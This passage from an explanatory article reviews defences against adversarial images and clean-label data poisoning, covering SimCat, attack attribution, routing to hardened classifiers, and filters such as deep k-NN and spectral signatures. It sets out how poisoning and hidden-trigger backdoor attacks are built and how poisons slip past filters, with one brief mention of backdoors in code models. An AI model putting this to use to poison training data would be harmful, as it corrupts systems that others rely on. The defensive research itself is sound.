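| MI-FGSM, SI-NI-FGSM, DIM | same | 93.5 |
| FGSM, BIM, DeepFool | different | 93.4 |
| PGD, ILA, DeepFool | different | 92.4 |
| FGSM, SI-NI-FGSM, PGD | same | 90.4 |

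On average, combinations of attacks from different groups scored 93.9%, and those from a single group scored 92.2%. With VGG-16 the scores were closer, at 87.8% and 87.5%. Peng and colleagues take this as support for choosing attacks from different groups.

A simpler explanation is also possible: the benefit of variety in their results may come largely from one attack, Carlini-Wagner. For both classifiers, every reported combination that included it did better than every combination that did not. With VGG-16, this held even for a combination from a single group. Replacing Carlini-Wagner with DeepFool, an attack from the same group, lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.4% when the rest of the set stayed the same. Perhaps training on Carlini-Wagner's small changes leads the detector to set its boundary close to the clean pictures, but the experiment was not designed to test this, and some of the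 differences are only a few tenths of a point.

Training on more attacks did not steadily improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 91.9% with two training attacks to 94.7% with three, but only to 95.0% with seven, even though each added attack also added more images. On SVHN, accuracy was 94.3% with three attacks, 91.3% with four and 95.0% with six.

Training on a combination of attacks did not always help other detectors. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that treats the outputs of a classifier's successive layers like words in a sentence, and uses a network designed to judge the mood of a text to decide whether the input has been attacked. Peng and colleagues trained this detector on one attack at a time, and then on their chosen combination of attacks. With ResNet-18, the combination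 raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 92.7%, but lowered it on ImageNet from 86.2% to 67.9%. The steganalysis detector improved on ImageNet, from 84.5% to 93.4%. The amount of training data also changed between these runs, which Peng and colleagues think partly explains why some detectors got worse.

### Detectors fitted to clean pictures only

A detector can also train on clean pictures alone, learning what is normal for them and flagging inputs that deviate from it. Every attack is unseen to such a detector, so it cannot overfit to particular attacks during training.

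Karkar and colleagues describe a simple detector that adds up the sizes of all the steps by which a classifier transforms its input. It flags any picture whose total falls below the 2nd or above the 98th percentile for clean pictures, so it would reject about 4% of clean pictures. They report that it catches a large share of the adversarial examples from some attacks. It misses any attack that keeps the total between those limits.

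Other methods look for inconsistencies. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, 2022) compares a classifier's activations across many random subspaces. It reports much better results on unseen attacks than comparable methods when all of them have only a small set of clean pictures. The method needs more clean pictures as the number of classes grows. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector based on inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. BEYOND ("Be Your Own Neighborhood") makes altered copies of each input and, like SimCat, uses a self-supervised encoder. It checks whether the copies have similar embeddings and receive the same label as the original. A clean picture should pass both checks because mild alterations have little effect on it, but an adversarial example may fail.

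Examples of attacks still seem useful when available. Wang and colleagues report that their detector outperformed BEYOND against AutoAttack, DeepFool and EAD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Subtle attacks can also remain hard to detect when a detector is fitted to clean images. The CLIP detector that Krakover and colleagues fitted to 200 clean images was much weaker against Carlini-Wagner than against PGD.

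Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, get their alarm from a disagreement between two ways of classifying the same embedding. They fine-tune an encoder on clean pictures, scale each embedding so that its entries are positive and add up to one, and compute a prototype for each class, as PAD does. They then look for the prototype c nearest to the input's embedding p under two measures:

- KL(c‖p) = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ), which is sensitive to small changes spread over many entries.
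- An "ℓ0" count of the entries for which |cᵢ − pᵢ| exceeds τ times the average difference, which is sensitive to large changes in a few entries.

The detector raises an alarm if the two measures choose different classes. Suppose an input has the embedding (0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and τ is 1.

| Class | Prototype | KL | Entries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.60 | 1 |
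| B | (0.05, 0.45, 0.15, 0.35) | 0.12 | 2 |

The detector rejects the input because KL is lower for class B but the count is lower for class A. Li and Shoukry prove that a change of limited size cannot move both measures to the same wrong class if the prototypes are far enough apart, both measures choose the right class for clean pictures, and some other conditions hold.

This condition is harder to meet with more classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the detector caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of the pictures it flagged had been attacked. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, it caught 94% of attacks, but only 71% of the pictures it flagged had been attacked. If half the test pictures were attacked, it rejected about 38% of the clean ones on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4% on CIFAR-10.

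## Can a detector tell which attack was used?

Detecting an attack does not identify it, so Moayeri and Feizi built a second version of SimCat that predicts which of several known attacks was used. With five examples of each of eight attacks, it identifies the right one about a quarter of the time on ImageNet. This is better than chance, but probably too inaccurate for choosing a defence to suit the attack, which is one of the two uses they propose. Classifiers trained on thousands of examples are much more accurate, but only on attacks included in their training.

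The other proposed use is to learn about the attacker. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* that security analysts trace ordinary cyberattacks to particular groups partly through the tools those groups favour, and suggest that the attack algorithm could be a similar clue. It would be a weak clue on its own, since anyone can download the standard attacks from public software libraries.

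### One score for each attack

To name attacks, SimCat keeps the same frozen encoder but computes one score per attack instead of a single score. With φ(x) for the embedding of a picture x, the score for attack i and its probability are

sᵢ = wᵢ · φ(x) + bᵢ

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where j runs over all the attacks on the list. The second formula is the softmax function, and SimCat picks the attack with the highest probability. If three attacks score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. For eight attacks the defender has to fit 8 × 2,049 = 16,392 values, and the fit still has a single best answer.

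The naming classifier trains only on attacked pictures and has no "clean" label. In use, it would receive the pictures the detector had already flagged.

### How often does SimCat name the right attack?

On SVHN, the classifier had to tell PGD with an ℓ2 limit from PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, and on ImageNet it had to choose among all eight attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The baselines' figures are again calculated from SimCat's reported gains. Random guessing would give 50% on SVHN and 12.5% on ImageNet.

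| Examples per attack | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN, two attacks:** SimCat | 60.6 | 64.1 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 81.5 | – |
| Fixed baseline | 51.7 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 61.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 50.7 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 71.6 | 61.9 | – |
| **ImageNet, eight attacks:** SimCat | – | 27.1 | 32.8 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 58.1 |
| Fixed baseline | – | 19.4 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 36.1 | 42.8 |
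| Fine-tuned baseline | – | 24.1 | 31.3 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 60.0 |

Identifying which attack was used is harder than detecting an attack. With 50 examples per attack on SVHN, SimCat's detection accuracy was 94.2% for one attack and 85.7% for the other, but it mistook one attack for the other almost one time in five. Extra examples also help identification more than detection. On ImageNet, doubling the examples from 50 to 100 raised identification accuracy by 9.2 percentage points and detection accuracy by 2.7.

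Moayeri and Feizi conclude from SimCat's large lead over the fixed baseline that self-supervised features are more sensitive to differences between attacks. The results for the fine-tuned baseline in their supplement weaken this conclusion. On ImageNet, it stayed within three points of SimCat throughout and was 1.9 points ahead at both 50 and 100 examples. With 400 or more training pictures, there seems to be little reason to prefer the frozen encoder for this task. On SVHN, fine-tuning was again erratic, dropping almost ten points when the examples doubled from 25 to 50.

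Some of SimCat's accuracy may come from differences other than the kind of attack. The ℓ∞ attack on SVHN could change a picture more than the ℓ2 attack, so a classifier could do fairly well just by judging the size of the change. On ImageNet, different attacks usually targeted different hardened classifiers. Dotter and colleagues found that the target network leaves its own recognisable trace, so SimCat may partly have learned to recognise the targets.

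### Which attacks look alike?

Dotter and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, using only the attacks that succeeded. The network had to distinguish three attacks, all of which measure the change to an image by ℓ2 distance. The table shows the percentage of each attack's images that the network identified correctly.

| Network attacked | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | All three |
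|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 62 | 48 | 97 | 70 |
| VGG16 | 30 | 83 | 97 | 70 |
| ResNet-50 | 57 | 78 | 99 | 78 |

The network rarely missed the fast gradient sign method but did poorly on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Both are designed to make very small changes, so it makes sense that the network would confuse them. On VGG16, it seems to have dealt with this by answering "DeepFool" most of the time. On handwritten digits, however, Carlini-Wagner was the easiest to identify (91% to 99%) and the fast gradient sign method the hardest (44% to 63%). A list of similar attacks based on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

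Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, tested how much the underlying picture makes an attack harder to identify. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 124,000 examples from 17 classes: four attacks at four budgets each, and one patch attack, which puts all its changes in one small area. Accuracy was 99.4% when the network was given only the change δ that the attack had added, but 54.8% when it was given the attacked picture, and the second result varied widely between training runs.

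A defender never sees δ, but can estimate it. Nicholson and Emanuele compressed each attacked picture x′ with JPEG, which removes much of the fine detail, and subtracted the result:

fingerprint = x′ − JPEG(x′)

Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky all have the value 100, and an attack changes them to 102, 98, 102 and 98. If the compression smooths them back to 100, the fingerprint is +2, −2, +2, −2, exactly what the attack added. In a patch of grass, the compression would also remove some of the real texture, so the fingerprint would contain both that texture and the attack's changes. The network still reached 85.1% on the fingerprints. It reached only 55.4% when the picture was reconstructed with compressed sensing, a more elaborate method.

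Most of the remaining confusion involved small budgets, especially for PGD with an ℓ2 limit. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more small ℓ2 budgets, accuracy fell to 72.1% on the fingerprints but only to 97.2% on the true changes. Since each budget counts as a class, the detector may sometimes have identified the right attack but the wrong strength, which matters less to a defender than identifying the wrong attack. SimCat's encoder receives the whole image, so a fingerprint might help it too, although an encoder trained on photographs may work poorly on images of leftover noise.

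### Working out what the attacker had access to

Knowing how an attacker worked can be more useful than knowing the attack's name. In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) look for signs that an attacker followed the gradient of the defender's own network, which would suggest that the attacker has a copy of it. They start a new six-step attack from the incoming picture and compare the network's gradients at each step. If the picture comes from PGD or a similar attack, the new attack continues the old one, and the gradients keep pointing in similar directions. They change more around a clean picture. Zhou and Patel summarise this pattern in two numbers, which a simple classifier trained on 50 pictures and their attacked versions uses to detect the attack.

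The classifier separated PGD-like attacks from others with an accuracy of 70.2% to 74.7% across three networks. This is a modest improvement over the 64.3% it would have scored by always answering "not PGD-like", since nine of the 14 equally large test sets contained other attacks. On CIFAR-10, it recognised only about 32% of PGD-like attacks, but it wrongly gave that label to only about 2% of the others. A "PGD-like" answer is therefore good evidence of such an attack, but a "not PGD-like" answer does little to rule one out.

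A defender who recognises PGD can also correct some of the network's errors. PGD often makes the correct class the network's least likely answer, so the defender can switch to that answer. This raised an ImageNet Swin Transformer's accuracy on PGD-like attacks from 0.4% to 36.7%. It made almost no difference for a ResNet-152, because the least likely class was usually not the correct one.

Other settings are harder to recover. Dotter and colleagues could not reliably distinguish between different budgets for the fast gradient sign method under an ℓ∞ limit, or between different settings of DeepFool under an ℓ2 limit. *SHERLOC* (2026) presents a framework for inferring an attacker's main properties from observed attacks. It criticises earlier methods for working only with particular families of attack and for assuming too much about how the attacker searches.

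### Sending a picture to a specialised classifier

Tramer and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple statistical setting, making a classifier more robust to one kind of change must make it less robust to another. A defender could avoid this trade-off by keeping several classifiers, each hardened against one attack, and sending each picture to the one that matches the attack used on it.

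*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PROTECTOR, a two-stage defence. The first stage predicts which type of change an input contains, and the second classifies the input with a model trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier adversarially trained defences by over 5% when the attacker could choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

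Whether routing would help with a few-shot system depends on how the errors combine. A rough calculation can use the four ImageNet-100 classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues hardened against ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. If the four attacks are equally common, the matching classifier labels a picture correctly 57.8% of the time on average, and a wrong one does so 12.7% of the time. The unprotected classifier is right 0.6% of the time. The calculation also uses SimCat's accuracies with 100 examples per attack, 79.2% for detection and 58.1% for naming, and assumes that the two kinds of error are independent.

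| What happens to an attacked picture | Share of pictures | Correctly classified | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and named correctly | 46.0% | 57.8% | 26.6 points |
| Detected but misnamed | 33.2% | 12.7% | 4.2 points |
| Not detected | 20.8% | 0.6% | 0.1 points |

The whole system would classify about 31% of attacked pictures correctly. The single classifier trained with LPIPS averages 44.8% on the same four attacks, without a detector or attack naming. If SimCat named every detected attack correctly, routing would reach 45.9%. With perfect detection, SimCat would have to name the attack correctly about 71% of the time for routing to match the single classifier.

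Routing does better on clean pictures because most of them go to the ordinary classifier. A false alarm does little harm, since the hardened classifiers still get most clean pictures right. If a fifth of clean pictures raised false alarms, the system would classify about 87% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 72.6% for the LPIPS classifier. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different budgets and different lists of attacks. Routing might still be a reasonable choice for a system that is rarely attacked.

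The defender can also use the naming classifier's probabilities to choose the classifier with the highest expected accuracy, which isn't always the one for the most likely attack. Suppose the naming classifier gives a picture a 60% chance of being an ℓ∞ attack and a 40% chance of being an ℓ2 attack. The ℓ∞ classifier is right on 55.7% of ℓ∞ attacks but only 3.7% of ℓ2 attacks, so its expected accuracy is 34.9%. The ℓ2 classifier is right on 46.1% of ℓ∞ attacks and 41.0% of ℓ2 attacks, so its expected accuracy is 44.1%, which makes it the better choice.

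Blending the classifiers' outputs can also reduce the effect of errors in naming the attack. In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router gives each classifier fᵢ a weight aᵢ(x), and the system outputs the weighted sum Σ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x). *Divided We Fall* (2025) combines experts for clean and adversarial inputs in this way and trains them together, so that the system can still work when an attack affects some of them. However, attackers can also target the router, as *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out.

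Identifying the broad group an attack belongs to may also be enough. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) works with time series, such as sensor readings, and sorts attacks into only two groups before choosing a model. One group contains the fast gradient sign method and its repeated versions, and the other contains attacks such as DeepFool and EAD. Confusing two attacks in the same group therefore doesn't affect the choice of model. The full system came within 2.02% of always picking the best model, while reducing computation by 77.68% on average. These figures also depend on how well the system matches new data to familiar datasets, so they do not show how accurate the grouping is.

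### An attack that is not on the list

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier with eight attack names will assign one of them to any picture. A high probability does not mean that the attack is familiar. Scores of −5, −6 and −7 produce the same 67%, 24% and 9% as scores of 2, 1 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With a linear rule, confidence can grow as a picture moves away from the training examples. If an unusual attack doubled all the numbers in the embedding, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 4, 2 and 0 (ignoring the constants bᵢ), and the top probability would rise from 67% to 87%.

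Recent systems differ in whether they detect an attack before naming it. *AD$^2$* (2026), on self-driving systems, uses a detector that can only label its input as benign or as one of three named attacks. It must therefore misname a new attack or label it benign, which is worse because no alarm follows. The paper also explores whether a detector can spot attacked camera images as anomalies without learning each attack's pattern. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) separates detection from naming for network traffic. One model labels the traffic as normal, an ordinary attack or adversarial, and a second model then names the adversarial method. This design can still raise an alarm for a new method, even if the second model misnames it.

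The simplest remedy is to answer "unknown" when the highest probability is below a threshold, but this fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest training with a loss designed for unfamiliar inputs, so that the classifier learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when an example belongs to none of them. The defender has to supply such examples for training, though, and a new attack may not resemble them.

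The harm from misidentifying an attack depends on how the answer is used. If a detector identifies a new variant of PGD as PGD, a router that uses this answer to choose a defence will pick the one for PGD, which may well work. But an investigator who relied on the same answer would wrongly conclude that the attacker had used a standard tool.

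## Can the same method find poisoned training data?

SimCat can also screen a training set before anyone trains a classifier on it. Moayeri and Feizi tested this with the same frozen encoder and linear rule, training the filter on only twenty poisoned images. The filter halved the success rate of the strongest attack, but only to about 40%. Filters that compare each image with its label need no examples of poisoning and have done better in their own tests, although attackers can evade them too.

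### How correctly labelled pictures mislead a classifier

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one photograph of a frog, the target, for a ship. The attacker takes some pictures of ships, alters them slightly and puts them where the victim will collect training data. These altered pictures, the poisons, still look like ships and carry the label "ship", so a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

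In the simplest case, the victim uses transfer learning. They download a pretrained encoder, freeze it and train only a linear classifier on the embeddings. The attacker alters the ship images so that their embeddings move towards the frog's. The classifier then learns to label embeddings in that area "ship", so it misclassifies the target frog as a ship.

Moayeri and Feizi used five attacks, which Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, had put into a common benchmark. Write f for the encoder, x_b for an original ship picture and x_t for the target. Feature Collision moves each poison's embedding onto the target's:

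minimise over x: ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

The second term keeps the poison looking like the original ship. The benchmark replaces it with a hard limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value.

If the victim uses a different encoder from the attacker's, the poison and the target may no longer coincide. Convex Polytope therefore surrounds the target with several poisons x₁, x₂, … and solves

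minimise ½ ‖f(x_t) − Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(x_t)‖², with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

It searches for both the poisons and the weights cⱼ. A perfect solution makes the target's embedding a weighted average of the poisons' embeddings, placing it inside the shape whose corners are those embeddings. This works because a linear classifier's score for a weighted average of embeddings is the same weighted average of their scores. If four equally weighted poisons score 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 for "ship" over "frog", the target scores 1, so the classifier also labels it a ship.

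Convex Polytope's objective stops improving once the target is just inside the shape, where a small difference between encoders can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes all the weights at 1/k for k poisons, which pulls the target to the centre. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the search. Making ten poisons took 7 minutes, compared with 603 minutes for Convex Polytope.

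The other two attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier err on any frog image that contains a particular patch, called the trigger. The attacker therefore also has to add the trigger to the image shown to the trained classifier. In the Clean-Label Backdoor, the attacker first alters each ship image adversarially to make the ship harder to recognise, then adds the patch. Because the ship's own features are weaker, the classifier is more likely to rely on the patch.

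*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) keeps the patch out of the training data. Its method resembles Feature Collision, but it moves the ships' embeddings towards those of frogs with the patch pasted on. At each step it samples new frog pictures, pastes the patch at random positions and pairs each poison with a patched frog with a similar embedding, so the backdoor also works on frog pictures the attacker never used. In tests with pairs of ImageNet classes, a patch covering less than 2% of an unseen picture could reduce accuracy from 98% to 40%.

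### Surrounding the target or landing on it

In a two-dimensional example, the frogs' embeddings lie within one unit of (0, 0), the ships' embeddings lie within one unit of (10, 0), and the target's embedding is at (0, 0). If Feature Collision succeeds completely, it puts every poison's embedding at (0, 0) too. A detector that uses only the embedding must then produce the same output for the poisons and the target.

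Convex Polytope might instead put four poisons at (3, 3), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3). Their average is the target, but each is more than four units from it, in an area with no clean pictures. A detector that flags any point far from the clean ones would catch all four. Moayeri and Feizi say this difference is probably why SimCat detects the two polytope attacks better than it detects Feature Collision.

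The explanation is incomplete because SimCat's rule is linear. The averaging that makes the attack work also applies to the detector's score, so if Bullseye Polytope worked perfectly, the target's score would equal the average of the four poisons' scores. A linear detector that flagged all four poisons would therefore flag the target too.

SimCat's good results on these attacks therefore suggest that the poisons did not fully surround their targets, perhaps because the pixel limit stopped them partway. If they had stopped at (4, 2) and (4, −2), the vertical line x = 2 would separate them from the target. In this two-dimensional example, the same line would also flag the ordinary ships, but a 2,048-dimensional embedding offers many more directions for separating poisons from clean pictures.

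### SimCat's test against its own encoder

Moayeri and Feizi used STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel images in ten classes. The victim trains on 2,500 clean images, 250 from each class, and the attacker adds 25 poisons aimed at one target. The victim uses the same encoder as SimCat, and the attacker has full knowledge of it. The poisons therefore interfere with the same embeddings that the detector uses, although the attacker does not try to evade the detector's linear rule.

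For each attack, Moayeri and Feizi made a set of poisons for each of 100 targets and reserved half of the sets for testing. To train a detector for one attack, they drew ten targets and took one poison aimed at each. They used the ten unaltered target pictures as the clean examples, so the detector had to learn the difference between the poisons and the pictures they imitate.

With these twenty pictures, detection was 85.3% accurate for Bullseye Polytope and 84.1% for Convex Polytope. A general detector for all five attacks, with ten poisons from each, was only 64.5% accurate, or 70.5% with Feature Collision left out.

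The Feature Collision poisons may have been hard to detect because they had barely moved and were still almost ordinary pictures. Moayeri and Feizi ran this attack for only 120 steps, compared with 1,200 for the polytope attacks. It is doubtful that landing on their targets made the poisons hard to detect, because 25 pictures labelled "ship" at a target's exact position would probably have changed its class, and the attack failed on all 50 test targets even without a filter.

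SimCat identified the right attack 52.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. It was 68.9% accurate at telling the two backdoor attacks from the other three, but if all five were equally common, always answering "not a backdoor" would be right 60% of the time. Without Feature Collision, SimCat's accuracy was 78.4% and that baseline would fall to 50%.

### What happens to the attacks after filtering

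Moayeri and Feizi used SimCat as a filter by running it over the whole training set, removing every flagged picture and training the classifier on the rest. They tried one detector trained on both polytope attacks, and a pair of detectors, each trained on one of the attacks, that removed a picture if either flagged it. Both versions used the same ten poisons from each attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

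| Attack | No filter | One detector | Two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 82 | 54 | 41.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 24 | 11.3 | 4 |
| Feature Collision | 0 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Average | 21.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Accuracy on clean test pictures | 86 | 86 | 85 |

The two detectors lowered the average success rate from 21.8% to 9.7% (the first figure should be 21.6%, going by the rows above it) and clean accuracy by about one point. But the average includes three attacks that hardly ever worked. A classifier with 86% accuracy is wrong 14% of the time, and if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put a picture in any particular one of them about 1.6% of the time. We would therefore expect success rates of 0% to 2% even without an attack.

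Bullseye Polytope is the main threat in this test, and it still succeeded 41.3% of the time. With only 50 targets, this figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Convex Polytope's success rate fell much further, from 24% to 4%.

The filter's training set contained both attacks that worked. The three unfamiliar attacks were already failing without the filter, so the test gives no evidence that the filter can stop an unfamiliar poisoning attack.

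These three attacks were also weak outside SimCat's test. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack roughly as its inventors had tested it, then ran it under standard conditions. On CIFAR-10, those conditions had the same pixel limit and number of poisons as SimCat's test, and almost the same training set size. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inventors' conditions | Standard, encoder known | Standard, encoder unknown |
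|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92 | 22 | 7 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 |

Small changes in the conditions had large effects. For example, flipping the target picture left to right reduced Feature Collision's success rate to 7%.

Bullseye Polytope's success also fell to 8.5% when the attacker did not know the encoder, a larger drop than SimCat's filter achieved. Keeping the encoder secret is not a complete defence, though. The benchmark gave the attacker only one network, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues built poisons against 18 substitute networks at once, with a larger pixel limit. Their attack worked 20% to 25% of the time even when those networks had trained on entirely different pictures from the victim's.

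### How many poisons get through?

A poisoning attack needs only some of its poisons to survive. Suppose an attack uses 25 poisons, and a filter catches each with a probability of 85%, independently of the others. On average, 25 × 0.15 = 3.75 poisons get through. The chance of catching all 25 is 0.85²⁵, or about 1.7%. For an even chance of stopping them all, the filter would have to catch each one with a probability of about 97.3%.

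The calculation treats SimCat's accuracy as its true-positive rate, although accuracy also depends on how many clean pictures it recognises. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because poisons aimed at the same target have related embeddings and the filter may tend to catch or miss them together. This would leave the average at 3.75 but make it more likely that all the poisons, or none of them, get through.

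Aghakhani and colleagues found that a few poisons can be enough. They hid Bullseye poisons in a training set of 500 pictures and tested eight victim networks. Three poisons succeeded 28% of the time, five 42.5% and ten 57.75%. Their training set was a fifth the size of SimCat's and their pixel limit was about three times as large, so these rates do not apply directly to SimCat. They also designed each group of poisons to work together, whereas the poisons that get past a filter are an arbitrary part of a larger group, and their average may miss the target.

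If the attacker can add more pictures, the filter's effect shrinks further. Under the same assumptions, about 167 poisons would leave 25 after filtering.

### Comparing a picture with its label

SimCat's filter does not check whether a picture's label matches its embedding. A poison carries the label "ship" but has an embedding more like a frog's, and this mismatch makes the attack work. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that looks for the mismatch directly. For each training picture, it finds the k pictures with the nearest embeddings and removes the picture if its label is not the most common one among them.

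Suppose five poisons labelled "ship" form a tight group among the frogs. With k = 3, each poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons, so the filter keeps it. With k = 11, at most four of the neighbours can be poisons and at least seven are frogs, so the filter removes it. The defender therefore needs k to be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender usually doesn't know this number, but Peri and colleagues found that much larger values of k also worked. They recommend setting k to one to two times the number of pictures in the largest class.

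They compared this filter with one that measures the distance of each picture from the average embedding of its class and removes the farthest.

| | Feature Collision: poisons removed | Clean pictures removed | Convex Polytope: poisons removed | Clean pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

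The distance filter missed half of the Feature Collision poisons but caught almost all of the Convex Polytope ones. This fits the idea that poisons placed around a target sit in more unusual places than poisons placed on top of it. But the tests also differed in size. The filter looked for the most unusual pictures among 50 poisons and about 5,000 clean pictures of the same class in the Feature Collision test, and among five poisons and about 45 clean pictures in the Convex Polytope test.

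The nearest-neighbour filter caught both kinds of poison. A detector that uses only embeddings cannot find a poison whose embedding exactly matches its target's, but a filter that also uses labels can find it easily, because its neighbours are labelled as frogs and it is not. Whether surrounding the target makes a poison easier to find therefore depends on the filter.

Bullseye Polytope is harder for this filter to catch. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack against the filter on sets of 500 pictures, 50 per class. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

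| k | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons | Convex, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 42.5 | 37.25 | 57.75 | 51.25 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 6.75 | 49.25 | 14 |
| 4 | 14.75 | 2.5 | 46.75 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0 | 31.25 | 3.25 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 15.25 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

When k was a little over twice the number of poisons, the filter stopped both attacks almost completely. It removed about 26 pictures to catch five poisons and about 31 to catch ten, so most of the discarded pictures were clean. This can be acceptable for a filter, since the victim loses only some training data.

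By the same rule, k would have to be above 50 for SimCat's 25 poisons, which is feasible with 250 pictures per class. Moayeri and Feizi did not run this comparison. The limit on how much SimCat's poisons could change each pixel was less than a third of the limit for those in the table. Less altered poisons might stay among the ships and pass the neighbour test, but they would probably be less effective. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.03, close to SimCat's 8/255, reduced the success of five Bullseye poisons from 42.5% to 33%.

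The neighbour test can also fail when the target belongs to none of the classes. Aghakhani and colleagues aimed poisons at photographs of flowers, which were not a class in the training set, so the poisons had no large group of clean flowers around them to outvote the label "ship". With k at 50, the attack still worked 66% of the time, although the same setting stopped it completely for ordinary targets. The filter stopped the attack for flowers only when k was above 150, and it then removed more than 70 of the 500 pictures, including 45 clean ones.

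### Looking for a second group within a class

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also need no examples of poisons, but they do need an upper limit on how many there are. They train a network on the suspect data and take the embeddings of all the pictures with one label. They subtract the average embedding and find the direction v in which the rest vary most. Each picture then gets the score

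τ = ( (embedding − average) · v )²

Each picture's score is the square of its distance from the average along the direction v. If 95 clean pictures lie near 0 along v and five poisons lie near 20, the average is about 1, so the clean pictures score about 1 and the poisons about 361. The defence removes the pictures with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisons, and trains a new network on the rest.

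The method works if the poisons are far enough from the clean pictures. Let ε here be the share of pictures that are poisons, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poisons from the clean pictures if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. With 5% poisons, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and with 1%, about 24σ. In SimCat's test, a class with 250 clean pictures and 25 poisons would need about 8σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

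On CIFAR-10, 250 poisons in a class of 5,000 were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of the pictures carrying the trigger. Filtering often removed every poison, and the error rate on pictures with the trigger then fell to within one percentage point of a clean network's. In one experiment, adding mislabelled cars to the cats raised the largest singular value, a measure of the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method failed on raw pixels, where natural variation between pictures hid the difference between poisoned and clean ones.

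But these poisons were mislabelled and carried a visible mark that the network could learn as a shortcut. When Saha and colleagues ran the method on their hidden-trigger poisons, which have correct labels and no visible patch, it missed most of them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

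### Judging a whole dataset, or waiting for the trigger

Some detectors try to avoid assumptions about the attack altogether. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, call their detector Diva "fully agnostic" because it should work with any type of data, model or attack and needs no clean sample. Diva computes statistics that describe how hard the classification task is, such as how much the classes overlap. It uses them to estimate how accurate a classifier would be on clean test data, a relationship it has learned from clean and poisoned versions of other datasets. If the classifier's measured accuracy on the suspect data is much higher than the estimate, Diva flags the whole dataset, not individual pictures.

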